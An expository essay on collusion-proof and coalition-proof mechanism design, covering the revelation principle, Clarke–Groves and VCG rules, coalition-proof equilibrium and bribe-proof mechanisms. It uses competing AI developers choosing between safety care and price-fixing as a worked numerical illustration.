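# Collusion-proof and coalition-proof mechanism design as a theory of safe coordination

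## Coordination, side deals and the people they can hurt

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not and who follow their own interests. Economists use it to compare auctions, taxes, voting procedures and regulatory schemes by the behaviour they lead to. The field began with work by Leonid Hurwicz in 1960 and 1972, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to the economics prize that Hurwicz shared that year with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. Most of the early results concern individuals who each decide alone. A related body of work, with roots in the game theory of the 1950s, concerns groups, such as bidders who agree beforehand who will win, or a firm and the inspector it pays to look away. It examines which rules and agreements still achieve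 their purpose when some of the parties can make a side deal, meaning any agreement alongside the official one.

Safety agreements between competitors are a hard case because the contacts that help rivals coordinate on safety can also help them fix prices. This problem is now practical. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, advocated slowing AI capabilities development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up.

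### Why rivals neglect precautions they all want

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) begins with a case from ice hockey. After a stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* reported in 1969 that players would not adopt helmets by individual choice. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. EconPort, an online economics teaching resource, quotes one player more fully: "I don't because the other guys don't." He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

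If going bareheaded gives the player a small edge whatever the others wear, it makes sense for him to do it. But once everybody does, the edge cancels out and the injuries remain, which leaves all of them worse off.

Developers of AI may be in the same position. They may value safety and still believe that a slower pace would leave them behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists earlier deployment and less evaluation among the possible results, but adds that this happens only under some conditions and that liability or the commercial value of a reliable product can change the outcome. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) isolates the temptation in a game where two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice gives a company a higher payoff in that round whatever its rival does, but also increases a private risk that the company faces later.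 The game lasts at least five rounds and, from the fifth on, has a 0.2 probability of ending after each round. It lasts nine rounds on average, and neither company knows in advance which round will be the last. Because the temptation is built into the rules, the game can illustrate how such a trap works but is not evidence that real laboratories are caught in one.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) points partly the other way. It models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the upstream provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates for others. In this model, a pact among all the firms to maximise their joint profit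 would reduce safety spending downstream. Whether rivals need to coordinate to be careful therefore depends on the market, and coordination alone does not show that they have become more careful.

AI also differs from hockey in who gets hurt. A helmet protects the person wearing it, whereas many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. One of its examples is a system that lets people make intimate imagery of someone without consent. The price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victim. Even if developers agreed on the amount of care that served them best jointly, it could still be less than the public would want.

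### Reports, incentives and the revelation principle

A compulsory helmet rule works in hockey because a referee can see whether a player is wearing one. Safety work is harder to observe. A developer usually knows better than anyone else how much another month of testing would cost it and how worrying its test results look, and it may have reasons to misstate both. Economists call this kind of private information a participant's type.

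A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into decisions and payments, with penalties counted as payments. The principal designs the mechanism to serve its own objective. Those who report or act within it are the participants (economists usually say "agents"). In his prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) imagines a trustworthy mediator to whom each participant reports separately and in confidence. The mediator then recommends to each what to do. Participants can lie, so the mediator's plan must make honesty in their interest. If participation is voluntary, the plan must also meet the participation constraint, which means that nobody is worse off than they would be by staying away.

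Myerson's own example has one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either 0 or 80 to the seller and either 100 or 20 to the buyer, with equal chances, and each knows only his or her own value. Trade can benefit both unless the values are 80 and 20. Suppose the plan is to ask both for their values and set the price halfway between them. An honest seller whose value is 0 sells at 10 to a buyer whose value is 20 and at 50 to a buyer whose value is 100, for an average profit of 30. If he claims a value of 80 instead, he loses the sale to the first buyer but sells to the second at 90, which raises his average profit to 45. He will therefore lie, and a buyer whose value is 100 has the same reason to.

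The repair changes what happens when a keen party meets a reluctant one. The mediator sets the price at the reluctant party's limit, 20 for the buyer and 80 for the seller, which is as far as the participation constraint allows. The mediator also lets these trades go ahead only five times in six. The keen seller now averages 33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. However, one encounter in twelve ends without a trade that would have benefited both sides. Some such loss is common when information is private and participation is voluntary.

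A designer looking for the best equilibrium outcome needs to consider only mechanisms that ask participants for their types and make honesty an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single participant gains by departing. According to the revelation principle, these truthful mechanisms can produce any outcome that participants reach in equilibrium under any other mechanism, including one with several rounds of offers or elaborate bidding. The proof starts with an equilibrium of the original mechanism, in which a participant of each type chooses a certain message. In a new mechanism, he states his type and the mediator sends that message for him. If he could gain by stating a false type, he could also have gained in the original mechanism by sending the false type's message, so his original choice could not have been part of an equilibrium.

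The argument compares what one participant gets with what he would get by changing his own message while the others keep theirs. It does not cover two participants who change their messages together. Laffont and Martimort (1997) state in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* that applying the principle to groups means assuming that the members cannot enforce agreements among themselves, or that the principal can prevent such agreements at no cost. Even a leak can upset a truthful plan. In Myerson's repaired scheme, a keen seller who found out that the buyer had reported herself as keen would expect 66.67 from lying and only 50 from honesty.

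A well-known rule for public projects makes the gap easy to see. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes it in its simplest version, after Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Everyone reports what a project is worth to him, the project goes ahead if the reports add up to more than its cost, and each person then pays the cost minus the sum of everybody else's reports. Honesty is the best report here whatever the others say, which makes this a dominant-strategy rule. (Myerson's repaired scheme is a Bayesian rule: honesty is best only on average, given what each party believes about the other.)

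Now suppose that a bridge costs 90 and is worth 20 to each of three neighbours. Its total value is only 60, so it isn't built if everyone reports honestly. One neighbour who exaggerated enough to get it built would pay 90 − 40 = 50 for something worth 20 to him. But two neighbours can gain by lying together, even though the rule gives no individual a reason to lie. If they each report 60, the reported total is 140, and each of them pays 90 − 80 = 10 and gains 10. The third neighbour, who was honest, receives 30. The organiser collects 20, hands out 30 and pays 90 for the bridge, for a loss of 100.

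### Who loses, and what holds the deal together

Economists call participants who coordinate their reports or actions a coalition. A side contract is a hidden agreement within the coalition about what to report or do and who pays whom. In the bridge example, the loser is the principal, here the organiser. Most of the formal literature is about losses to the principal, and in it a mechanism is collusion-proof if it produces the intended outcome despite the side contracts the model allows.

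Participants outside the coalition can also lose. If three farmers decide by majority how to share the bill for a drainage system, two of them can agree to make the third pay all of it. Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, warn that a coalition of some participants "may prey on noncollusive agents as much as on the principal", and that the principal then has to protect those agents' interests too.

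Outsiders are in a weaker position than either. An outsider is a person whom the outcome affects but who has no report, vote or payment in the mechanism, such as the customer of a cartel or the person in the faked picture. The definition of collusion-proof does not mention outsiders, so a mechanism that reliably delivers its intended outcome is collusion-proof even if that outcome is bad for them. Outsiders have some protection when the principal is a government that counts their losses as its own. They have much less when rivals write an agreement for themselves, because the participants are then also the principal and none of them bears the public's losses.

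A side deal also has to be enforced, and much of the theory assumes that a binding contract does this. In Che and Kim's version, the participants first accept the official mechanism, and then a third party proposes a collusive arrangement. The arrangement binds their later actions if all of them accept it; otherwise there is no collusion and everyone acts independently. Assuming a binding contract favors the colluders, because courts do not enforce price-fixing contracts and colluders must rely on a private substitute, such as a threat or a deposit with a trusted friend.

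Some deals need no enforcement because no party gains by breaking them alone, even in a single encounter. The Academy's paper cites Robert Wilson's 1979 analysis of auctions in which bidders buy shares of a divisible good and all pay the same price per unit. Wilson found equilibria in which the bidders divide the good among themselves at a very low price. Each bids aggressively for any quantity below the share he expects. A rival who wanted more than his own share would have to beat those bids and pay the higher price on everything he bought, so he keeps to his share and the seller loses badly. Paul Klemperer has argued that this kind of implicit collusion has plagued many real auctions, including the British electricity market. Such an understanding is safe against any one bidder leaving it, but not necessarily against a group leaving together, which game theorists cover with separate definitions.

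Repeated dealings can also sustain a side deal. Rivals who expect to meet again may keep a bargain that each would otherwise break, because a rival who broke it would lose the others' future cooperation. This works only if they can detect breaches and care enough about the future. The right remedy depends on what sustains the deal. Refusing to enforce a contract does not stop collusion that the auction rules themselves sustain, and redesigning the auction may do little to stop collusion among firms that meet every month for years.

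### Three developers: an illustration

The numbers below are illustrative. They were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the actual AI industry. Everyone in the example knows all of them, so there is no private information yet.

Three developers each choose whether to take care. Taking care costs a developer 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to every developer, including the one who takes it, and 6 to the public. A developer who takes care therefore loses 1 on balance, whatever the others do, so without intervention none of them takes care and everyone gets 0. If all three do, each receives 9, pays 4 and nets 5, while the public gains 18. If a regulator could observe care and charged 2 for neglecting it, each developer would be better off by 1 taking care than neglecting it, and all three would take care.

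The developers can also agree on high prices, which are worth 2 more to each of them and cost the public 10. A developer who undercuts the other two gets 3 instead of 2, and a low price is each developer's best individual choice. So, like the safety agreement, the price agreement does not hold in a single round without a binding contract or a penalty.

| Agreements that hold | Each developer | Developers together | Public |
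|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High prices only | 2 | 6 | −10 |
| Safety only | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Safety and high prices | 7 | 21 | 8 |

The developers prefer the last row, while the public prefers the third. High prices give the developers 6 but take 10 from the public, a net loss of 4. Even so, the public gets 8 when both agreements are in force, compared with 0 when the developers agree on nothing. With these numbers, a government that could only allow all agreements or forbid them all would serve the public better by allowing them. If high prices took 20 from the public instead of 10, the public would get −2 in the last row, and a complete ban would serve it better.

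## Agreements that no group of parties wants to break

Developers who cannot sign a binding contract can still talk to each other. Whether they can keep the safety agreement, the price agreement or both through talk alone depends on who could gain by leaving. One developer might leave alone, or two might leave together at the expense of the third.

### Nash, strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

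The equilibrium described earlier, from which no single participant gains by departing, is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash. An agreement with no outside enforcement has to be at least a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise somebody would break it. But Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, point out that this is not enough when people can discuss their plans, because several of them may find a joint change that benefits each of them.

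Robert Aumann had proposed a much tougher standard in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group, whether a pair or all the players, can make every member better off by changing its choices together while everyone else stays put.

*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses the prisoners' dilemma to argue that Aumann's standard is too demanding. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it is not strong, because both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The game therefore has no strong equilibrium. But each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate, so it seems odd to call mutual defection unstable because of a promise that nobody would keep.

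Bernheim and colleagues introduced coalition-proof equilibrium, which considers only group moves that would themselves last. They assume that players can discuss their choices freely but cannot make binding commitments. Economists call such discussion cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, as in Crawford (1998), *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*. A breakaway group can't bind its members either, so its own plan has to be stable too. The definition starts with one player and adds the others one at a time.

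With one player, an agreement is coalition-proof if the player is making his best choice.

With two players, an agreement is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is his best given what the other does. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing agreement is better for both.

Fixing one player's choice in a three-player game leaves a smaller game between the other two. Their part of the agreement must be coalition-proof in that smaller game, meaning that they have no other pair of choices that both prefer and that neither would then abandon. If this is true of every pair, and each player is also making his best individual choice, the three-player agreement is self-enforcing. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing agreement is better for all three.

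The four-player definition builds on the three-player one in the same way, and so on for larger games. *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes* (Shinohara, 2020) gives the general form. Moreno and Wooders express the same idea in terms of departures from an agreement. Any departure by a single player is self-enforcing. A departure by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing departure that benefits all the smaller group's members. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing departure that benefits all its members. Every strong equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

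### The three developers in a single round

In the running example, care costs a developer 4 and brings 3 to each of the three developers. Without a penalty, the only Nash equilibrium is universal neglect, which gives everyone 0. This equilibrium is not strong, because all three could switch to care and get 5 each, and even two could switch without the third and get 6 − 4 = 2 each. But neither switch would last, because one of the three could then drop out and get 6 instead of 5, and one of the two could drop out and get 3 instead of 2. Universal neglect is therefore coalition-proof, even though it is bad for the developers and the public.

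With the regulator's fine of 2 for neglect, each developer still gets 5 when all three take care. If only one developer neglects care, it gets 6 − 2 = 4. If two do, each gets 3 − 2 = 1, and if all three do, each gets −2. No group gains by neglecting care, so universal care is now a strong equilibrium.

The price choice changes this. Each developer gets 5 under the agreement on care and low prices and would get 7 with care and high prices, so all three would like to switch together. But a developer who undercuts the other two gets 8, and as long as a low price is each developer's best choice whatever the others charge, any high-price deal gives someone a reason to undercut. Care with low prices is therefore coalition-proof. It is not a strong equilibrium, because all three would prefer to raise prices together. Since the game has no other Nash equilibrium, it has no strong equilibrium.

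This result is good for the public, which gets 18, but it depends on the fine. Without the fine, the safety agreement and the price agreement both break down because each developer gains by leaving. The fine makes care worthwhile for a developer acting alone but does not reduce the temptation to undercut.

Moreno and Wooders prove a more general result that covers these cases. Suppose we remove every action that is strictly worse for a player than some alternative, whatever the others do, and repeat this with the remaining actions until no more can be removed. If only one outcome is left, it is coalition-proof. If a group plans a joint move that uses removed actions, the player assigned the one removed earliest would do better with another action, so he leaves the group and its plan fails.

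The word "strictly" matters for mechanism design. Under the Clarke–Groves rule for the bridge, honesty is a dominant strategy, but often a lie does just as well. If two neighbours have both exaggerated their value to 60 and one of them goes back to an honest report, the bridge still goes ahead and he still pays 10. Neither gains by breaking the deal, so it is self-enforcing, and honest reporting is not coalition-proof. The neighbours need no contract or threats, but they do need some trust, because a liar whose partner went back to honesty would pay 50 for the bridge and lose 30.

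### Firms that choose how much to produce

*Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to several economic problems, including entry deterrence and Cournot oligopoly. In Cournot's model, a few firms each choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The model fits the assumption that parties can talk freely but can't make binding commitments well, since antitrust law may prevent competitors from signing an enforceable contract on output even if they can still discuss it.

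Suppose three firms produce at no cost, and the price is 120 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 30, the price is 30 and each earns 900. If all three cut output to 20, the price rises to 60 and each earns 1,200. But a firm that goes back to 30 then earns 1,500, so the cut does not last. Two firms can also gain without the third by cutting to 25 each, which earns them 1,000 each, but one that returns to 30 earns 1,050. With one firm's output fixed at 30, the other two firms' outputs are stable only when each produces 30. The Nash equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof but not strong, and if the firms interact only once, consumers keep the lower price of 30.

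Shinohara describes a much wider class of games, in which each player's best choice falls or stays the same when rivals do more, and in which more activity by rivals always helps the others or always hurts them. Cournot competition and private contributions to a public good are standard examples. If players use pure strategies and a group moves only when every member strictly gains, the coalition-proof equilibria of these games are exactly the Nash equilibria. Talk without commitment does not upset any of them, so it cannot help an analyst choose between them when there are several. Shinohara also found that standards between coalition-proof and strong do not narrow the set if they require a group's new plan to be a Nash equilibrium among its own members. Narrowing it would require allowing some joint moves that a member would immediately abandon.

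### Coordinated play and the laboratory

Talking also lets people coordinate in ways the original definition leaves out. Moreno and Wooders illustrate this with a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two.

The game has three Nash equilibria, none of which is coalition-proof in the 1987 sense. In two of them, players 1 and 2 choose the same side and player 3 wins by choosing the opposite side, but players 1 and 2 can then win by switching together. In the third, everyone chooses at random, so all three match only a quarter of the time and players 1 and 2 lose an average of half a penny each. They can do better by both choosing heads, since player 3 will then match them half the time.

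Players 1 and 2 would do best to toss one coin between them and both follow it. Player 3 cannot predict the result, everyone's average payoff is 0, and no group can improve on that. Moreno and Wooders therefore define coalition-proof equilibrium over correlated strategies, in which players can link their random choices. Players need no special device to do this. In another of their examples, two firms must each decide whether to enter a market that can support only one. If both decide at random, each loses half a unit on average. If they first make public announcements and follow them whenever they differ, the average loss falls to 5/16.

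Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, had people play the coin game for money. Three players, called Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing; otherwise White earned $15. Before choosing, they could type messages for 15 minutes, either privately to one player or to the whole group. They played anonymously and only once, so no one could punish a broken promise or credibly offer to share the winnings.

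In 69 plays, Blue and Red chose the same figure 59 times. They won 31 times, close to the half expected if they shared a coin toss and well above the quarter expected if each chose at random independently. The ten mismatches do not fit the theory as it stands, but judging by the transcripts, most were probably due to confusion. Four seem to have come from last-minute proposals to change the plan, and in three a player did not choose the figure he had agreed to.

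Moreno and Wooders therefore allowed for players sometimes choosing at random, with an estimated probability of about 16 per cent. They could still reject every mixture of the three Nash equilibria (test statistic 34.61, against a threshold of 9.49) but not the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium (4.42, against 12.59). In extra sessions where people played three times with new partners, the estimated error rate fell to 2.5 per cent after the first play.

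The experiment is good evidence that people who can talk will act as a group, but it is less informative about the distinctive part of the theory, because Blue and Red had identical interests and neither could gain by betraying the other. In this game the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium also meets the stronger standard, in which no group at all can gain, so the results are not evidence for one concept over the other. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing* (2000) calls for the same caution. It reports on simple two-player games with a good and a bad equilibrium. Play converged on the bad one without communication, and non-binding talk moved it towards the good one, as coalition-proofness implies for two players. An experiment in which each member of the group could gain by double-crossing the others would be more relevant to developers deciding whether to trust a price deal.

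### When no agreement is stable

With three or more players, a game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, gives the example of three people who vote secretly on how to divide a dollar. If at least two vote for the same division, it takes effect; otherwise nobody gets anything. Suppose two of them agree to take half each. The excluded person can offer one of them 60 cents and keep 40, which makes both better off. The newly excluded person can then make a counteroffer, and so on without end. Developers who decided by majority vote how to share a fixed quota of computing power would have much the same problem.

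Even when players can correlate their strategies, there may be no agreement that no group wants to break. Moreno and Wooders show this with a game from Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg in which any two of the three players can secure payoffs of 3 and 2 and leave the third with nothing. The player getting 2 can always team up with the player getting 0, which raises their payoffs to 3 and 2.

Ambrus argues that this casts doubt on the concept even in games where a coalition-proof equilibrium exists. He constructs a three-player game with only one such equilibrium. All three players would be better off in another part of the game, whatever happened there, but that part contains no stable agreement. Under the definition, players can move only to a specific stable agreement, so the original equilibrium still counts as coalition-proof.

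In his alternative, a group can agree to rule out certain actions without settling on an exact plan, provided that every member expects to do better under the restriction than by taking an action it excludes. The players apply such restrictions repeatedly until no group can find another. In games with finitely many actions, this procedure always leaves at least one outcome. Suppose each of the three voters receives an extra $100 if they all propose divisions that give everyone at least a quarter of the dollar. Coalition-proofness still gives no prediction. In Ambrus's theory, everyone proposes at least a quarter for each voter, but the division of the last quarter remains open. This prediction is not exact, but it may be as precise as the situation allows. The procedure can also lead to a bad outcome. In another of Ambrus's games, two players predictably pursue a joint gain, the third responds,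 and all three end up worse off than in an equilibrium they could have reached.

### Who may object next

Another difficulty with the 1987 definition is that once a group breaks away, only its members may make a further change. Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, shows why this can give the wrong answer. In the example, an agreement gives players 1 and 2 a payoff of 2 each and player 3 a payoff of 1. By switching together, players 1 and 2 can get 3 each and leave player 3 with nothing. Neither of them would then switch again, so the original agreement is not coalition-proof. But player 3 can respond by changing his own choice, which brings his payoff back to 1, raises player 2's to 4 and reduces player 1's to 1. If player 1 had foreseen this, he would never have joined the breakaway, and the original agreement would have held.

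Xue's remedy is to model the negotiation itself. Any group can announce what it will do if the others stick to their present choices. Any other group can then object in the same way, whether or not its members belonged to the first. Players consider where the chain of objections will end and ignore the temporary payoffs along the way. A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof if no group can start a chain that leads to another negotiation-proof equilibrium which all its members prefer. This definition is circular, so Xue uses the stable sets of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which specify all acceptable outcomes together.

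Chander (2015), in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set*, allows members of a breakaway group to join forces with people it left behind. He uses an old example with two factories and a laundry that suffers from their smoke. The three can earn $40,000 together and agree to split it as $5,250 and $9,750 for the factories and $25,000 for the laundry. The second factory and the laundry could earn $36,000 without the first factory, so they might leave and take $10,000 and $26,000. But the second factory could then desert the laundry for the first factory. The two factories can earn $15,000 together, enough to give the second $11,000, and the laundry is left with $24,000, which is less than the $25,000 it would have received under the original agreement.

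Chander assumes that a group can divide its earnings as it likes, so his theory does not simply replace coalition-proofness in games without contracts. He notes that Bernheim and colleagues had already discussed in a footnote how general and difficult such objections are. Farsighted definitions can allow agreements that the 1987 definition rules out, but they require each party to predict a long series of reactions by every other party. The restriction to members of the breakaway group is easier to defend if the group's plan stays secret until everyone has acted, because the people left behind then cannot respond in time.

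### Outsiders do not count

Unlike the laundry in Chander's example, which can bargain with the factories, the public in the developers' example has no way to bargain. The definitions of strong and coalition-proof equilibrium also do not include the public's payoff. The single-round result was good for the public only because developers were tempted to undercut each other.

A small change in the numbers reverses this result. Suppose customers are slow to change supplier, so a developer earns only 1 from undercutting, compared with 2 from keeping to the high price. A developer who charges a high price while a rival charges a low one loses 1. Everything else stays the same, including the fine for neglecting care. With care and high prices, each developer gets 7, and one who undercuts gets 6. No larger group can do better by leaving the agreement either, so care with high prices is now a strong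 equilibrium. Care with low prices is no longer even coalition-proof, because all three developers can raise their prices together and none will then lower them again. The public gets 8 instead of 18. If high prices cost the public 1,000 instead of 10, the same agreement would still be a strong equilibrium.

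## Limits on mechanisms that must resist every bribe

In the last examples, the developers could only talk. If they can also pay each other, a group can compensate any member who would lose from a joint move, which makes many more deals worthwhile. A cautious designer might want a mechanism that resists all such deals, whatever the participants' types and however much they know about each other. Few mechanisms do, and most of those make little use of what the participants know.

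### How groups defeat Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules

The best-known dominant-strategy rule is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. His bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so he can do no better than bid his true value. The Clarke–Groves rule from the bridge example uses the same idea, and economists call the family Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG. These mechanisms choose the decision with the highest total reported value. In the usual version, each participant pays a tax equal to the loss his report causes the others, so he pays nothing if his report doesn't change the decision.

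Under these rules, a participant's payoff is his own value plus the values the others report, minus an amount he cannot influence. The mechanism maximises the total reported value, so reporting his value honestly makes it maximise his payoff.

Suppose three bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 10, 8 and 3. If all three bid honestly, the top bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2. But he can pay the second bidder 2 to bid 3. The seller then receives 3 instead of 8, the top bidder gains 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, and the second bidder gains 2 instead of nothing.

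Participants can distort a public decision without any bribe, as with the bridge, and the loss can fall on another participant instead of the organiser. Suppose a project is worth +1, +1 and −5 to three people after they have paid their shares of its cost. Honest reports add up to −3, so the project is rejected. If the first two people each report +10, the total is 15 and the project passes. Neither of them pays a tax, because if either one's report were removed, the other two would still add up to 5 and the project would still pass. The first two each gain 1, and the third loses 5.

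Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that when there are two possible decisions and people may value them in any way, no Clarke–Groves mechanism withstands coalitions of any given size smaller than the whole group if members can pay each other (recounted in Schummer 2000, *Manipulation through Bribes*).

The proof is short for a pair and a yes-or-no project. The mechanism's total payment to the pair can depend on their reports only through the decision, because otherwise they would choose whichever reports brought in the most money for the same decision. Under a Groves rule, each member always receives a term that does not depend on his own report, and if the project passes he also receives the sum of everyone else's reported values. When the project fails, the pair receives only the two terms, so their sum must stay the same whatever the pair reports. This is possible only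 if neither term varies with the partner's report. When the project passes, each member also receives the other's reported value, so the pair's income rises by one for every unit that either adds to his report, and they exaggerate.

A designer who insists on efficiency can rarely avoid this result. Schummer cites a proof by Bengt Holmström that in most settings where types vary continuously, the Groves rules are the only dominant-strategy rules that always choose the decision with the highest total value.

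### From continuous payoffs to a constant rule

Schummer dropped the efficiency requirement and considered a much weaker form of collusion, in which one participant reports honestly and pays one other to misreport. A rule is bribe-proof if no such payment can leave both better off. This means a participant's true report must maximise both his own payoff and the sum of his payoff and any one other participant's. Schummer assumes that the two trust each other to keep the deal, but his results hold even if part of every bribe is lost in the transfer.

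In his argument, Ann might take a bribe from Bob, and everyone's report except Ann's is held fixed. Each report Ann could make leads to a decision and a payment, and under a dominant-strategy rule her honest report leads to the combination she likes best. A small change in her type therefore changes her payoff only slightly. Her honest report also maximises the sum of her payoff and Bob's, so that sum changes only slightly too. Bob's payoff is the sum minus Ann's payoff, so it also changes continuously with Ann's type.

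The second step is easiest when there are finitely many possible decisions. Ann's menu is then finite too, and any item she would choose after a small enough change in her tastes is already one of her favourites. She could therefore report the slightly different type without losing anything, and Bob would pay her to do so if it helped him. Under a bribe-proof rule, then, no small enough change in Ann's type can raise Bob's payoff, whatever her initial type. Since his payoff also cannot jump, it must be constant if the set of types is connected, meaning that a continuous path of possible types joins any two of them. With infinitely many decisions, Schummer also requires valuations to change smoothly along the path, at a bounded rate.

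The decision can still depend on people's reports even if nobody's report affects anyone else's payoff. Schummer imagines two neighbouring offices. One has a noisy air conditioner that costs the neighbour 1 whenever it runs, and its owner may run it if he pays the neighbour 1. The neighbour controls his own quiet machine. The outcome depends on both people's tastes, but neither has any reason to pay the other to misreport.

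The third step rules out such cases by assuming a richer set of types. For any type and any decision, there must be another possible type that values that decision more relative to every alternative. If the rule could lead to either of two results, some type of Ann would strictly prefer one and some type of Bob would strictly prefer the other. Since neither one's payoff can depend on the other's report, each would have to get his or her favourite, which is impossible. The rule must therefore be constant, whatever the reports. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the same conclusion under a weaker richness condition and without requiring either finitely many decisions or smooth preferences.

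One of Schummer's examples, applied here to testing periods, shows that these conditions matter. Suppose a regulator asks three developers how many weeks of testing they want and requires the median answer of all three. They want 4, 6 and 10 weeks, so the requirement is 6. If every developer loses 1 for each week the requirement differs from its ideal, this rule is bribe-proof. For example, the developer that wants 6 weeks would lose 2 by reporting 4, and the developer that wants 4 would gain only 2, so no bribe could leave both better off.

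But suppose each week away from its ideal costs the fastest developer 3 and the others still 1. A change from 6 weeks to 4 is then worth 6 to the fastest developer, which can pay the middle one 4 to misreport. Both come out ahead by 2, and the slowest developer loses 2. The rule also fails if the regulator can impose only 4, 8 or 12 weeks, because the middle developer is indifferent between 4 and 8 and will accept a tiny bribe to misreport. With more developers, the rule can fail even when all the costs are equal. If five developers want 4, 4, 6, 9 and 10 weeks, a change from 6 weeks to 4 is worth 4 in total to the two fastest and costs the middle one only 2.

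The parties to a bribe must also recognise that the deal is worth making, and Jacques Crémer found in 1996 that some Groves rules resist collusion by pairs who don't know each other's types. But bribery can still occur when two bidders don't know each other's values. In *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions*, Eső and Schummer (2002) let one such bidder offer the other a fixed sum to bid zero, and they found that an equilibrium with bribery always exists. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the bribe is 0.2, their conditions imply that the first bidder offers it when his value is above about 0.24, and his rival accepts when hers is below about 0.79. He can therefore win when his value is 0.3 and hers is 0.7. An equilibrium without bribery also exists, but it depends on implausible beliefs about who would offer a bribe.

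### Fixed prices

A bribe-proof mechanism can still let people choose for themselves at a price nobody can influence. For example, a seller of software licences can offer each customer a take-it-or-leave-it price set in advance. No customer's answer affects what another pays, so customers have no reason to bribe each other. Schummer's theorem does not rule this out, because customers don't care who else gets a licence. Andrew Goldberg and Jason Hartline studied auctions in which groups up to a certain size can make side payments. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (Hagen, 2023) cites their work as one of several studies that lead to fixed prices or similarly rigid rules.

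Fixed prices lose this protection when there are too few items. Suppose the seller has one item, charges 5 and draws the winner at random from those willing to pay. With values of 10, 8 and 3, the first two bidders each have a one-in-two chance. But the third can also enter the draw and agree to hand the item to the first if he wins. This raises their joint chance to two in three and cuts the second bidder's to one in three. The seller still receives 5, so only the honest bidder loses. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) shows that under posted prices in general, collusion leaves revenue unchanged but may harm honest bidders.

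Hagen considers a buyer who wants several identical units from suppliers whose costs she doesn't know. Each extra unit costs a supplier more than the last. If suppliers can pass both money and units to each other, the only dominant-strategy mechanism that withstands this pays everyone the same fixed price per unit, possibly with lump-sum payments added, and lets each supply as much as he likes. If prices differed, suppliers could profit by trading units. Suppose one supplier is paid 9 per unit, and another is paid 6 but can make an extra unit for 7. The first can buy that unit from the second for 8 and deliver it as his own.

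The buyer has more freedom if suppliers can coordinate their reports but cannot compensate each other. Economists call a rule group strategy-proof if no joint misreport makes one member of a group better off without making another worse off. Hagen finds that a group strategy-proof rule that pays everyone the same price and treats suppliers alike can have at most as many different prices as there are suppliers. Suppose two suppliers can make one unit each, at costs of 4 and 12, and the buyer will pay 10 per unit if both take part and 6 if only one does. The expensive supplier drops out because he would lose 2 even at a price of 10, and the other sells at 6 for a profit of 2. With side payments, the cheaper supplier could pay him 3 to stay, because the higher price would raise the cheaper supplier's profit by 4.

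Even this weaker protection restricts what a buyer can achieve. If participation is voluntary, a buyer using a group strategy-proof mechanism buys nothing when suppliers' costs are high enough. No such mechanism can always assign a given quantity to the cheapest suppliers, whether or not participation is voluntary. When suppliers' costs are independent and drawn from the same distribution, a single well-chosen price serves the buyer at least as well as multiple prices.

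### When the operator joins the coalition

All these results assume that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of 10 and 8, the seller could tell the winner that the second bid was 9.90, and the winner could not check. In 2020, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li called an auction credible if the seller cannot profit by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect.

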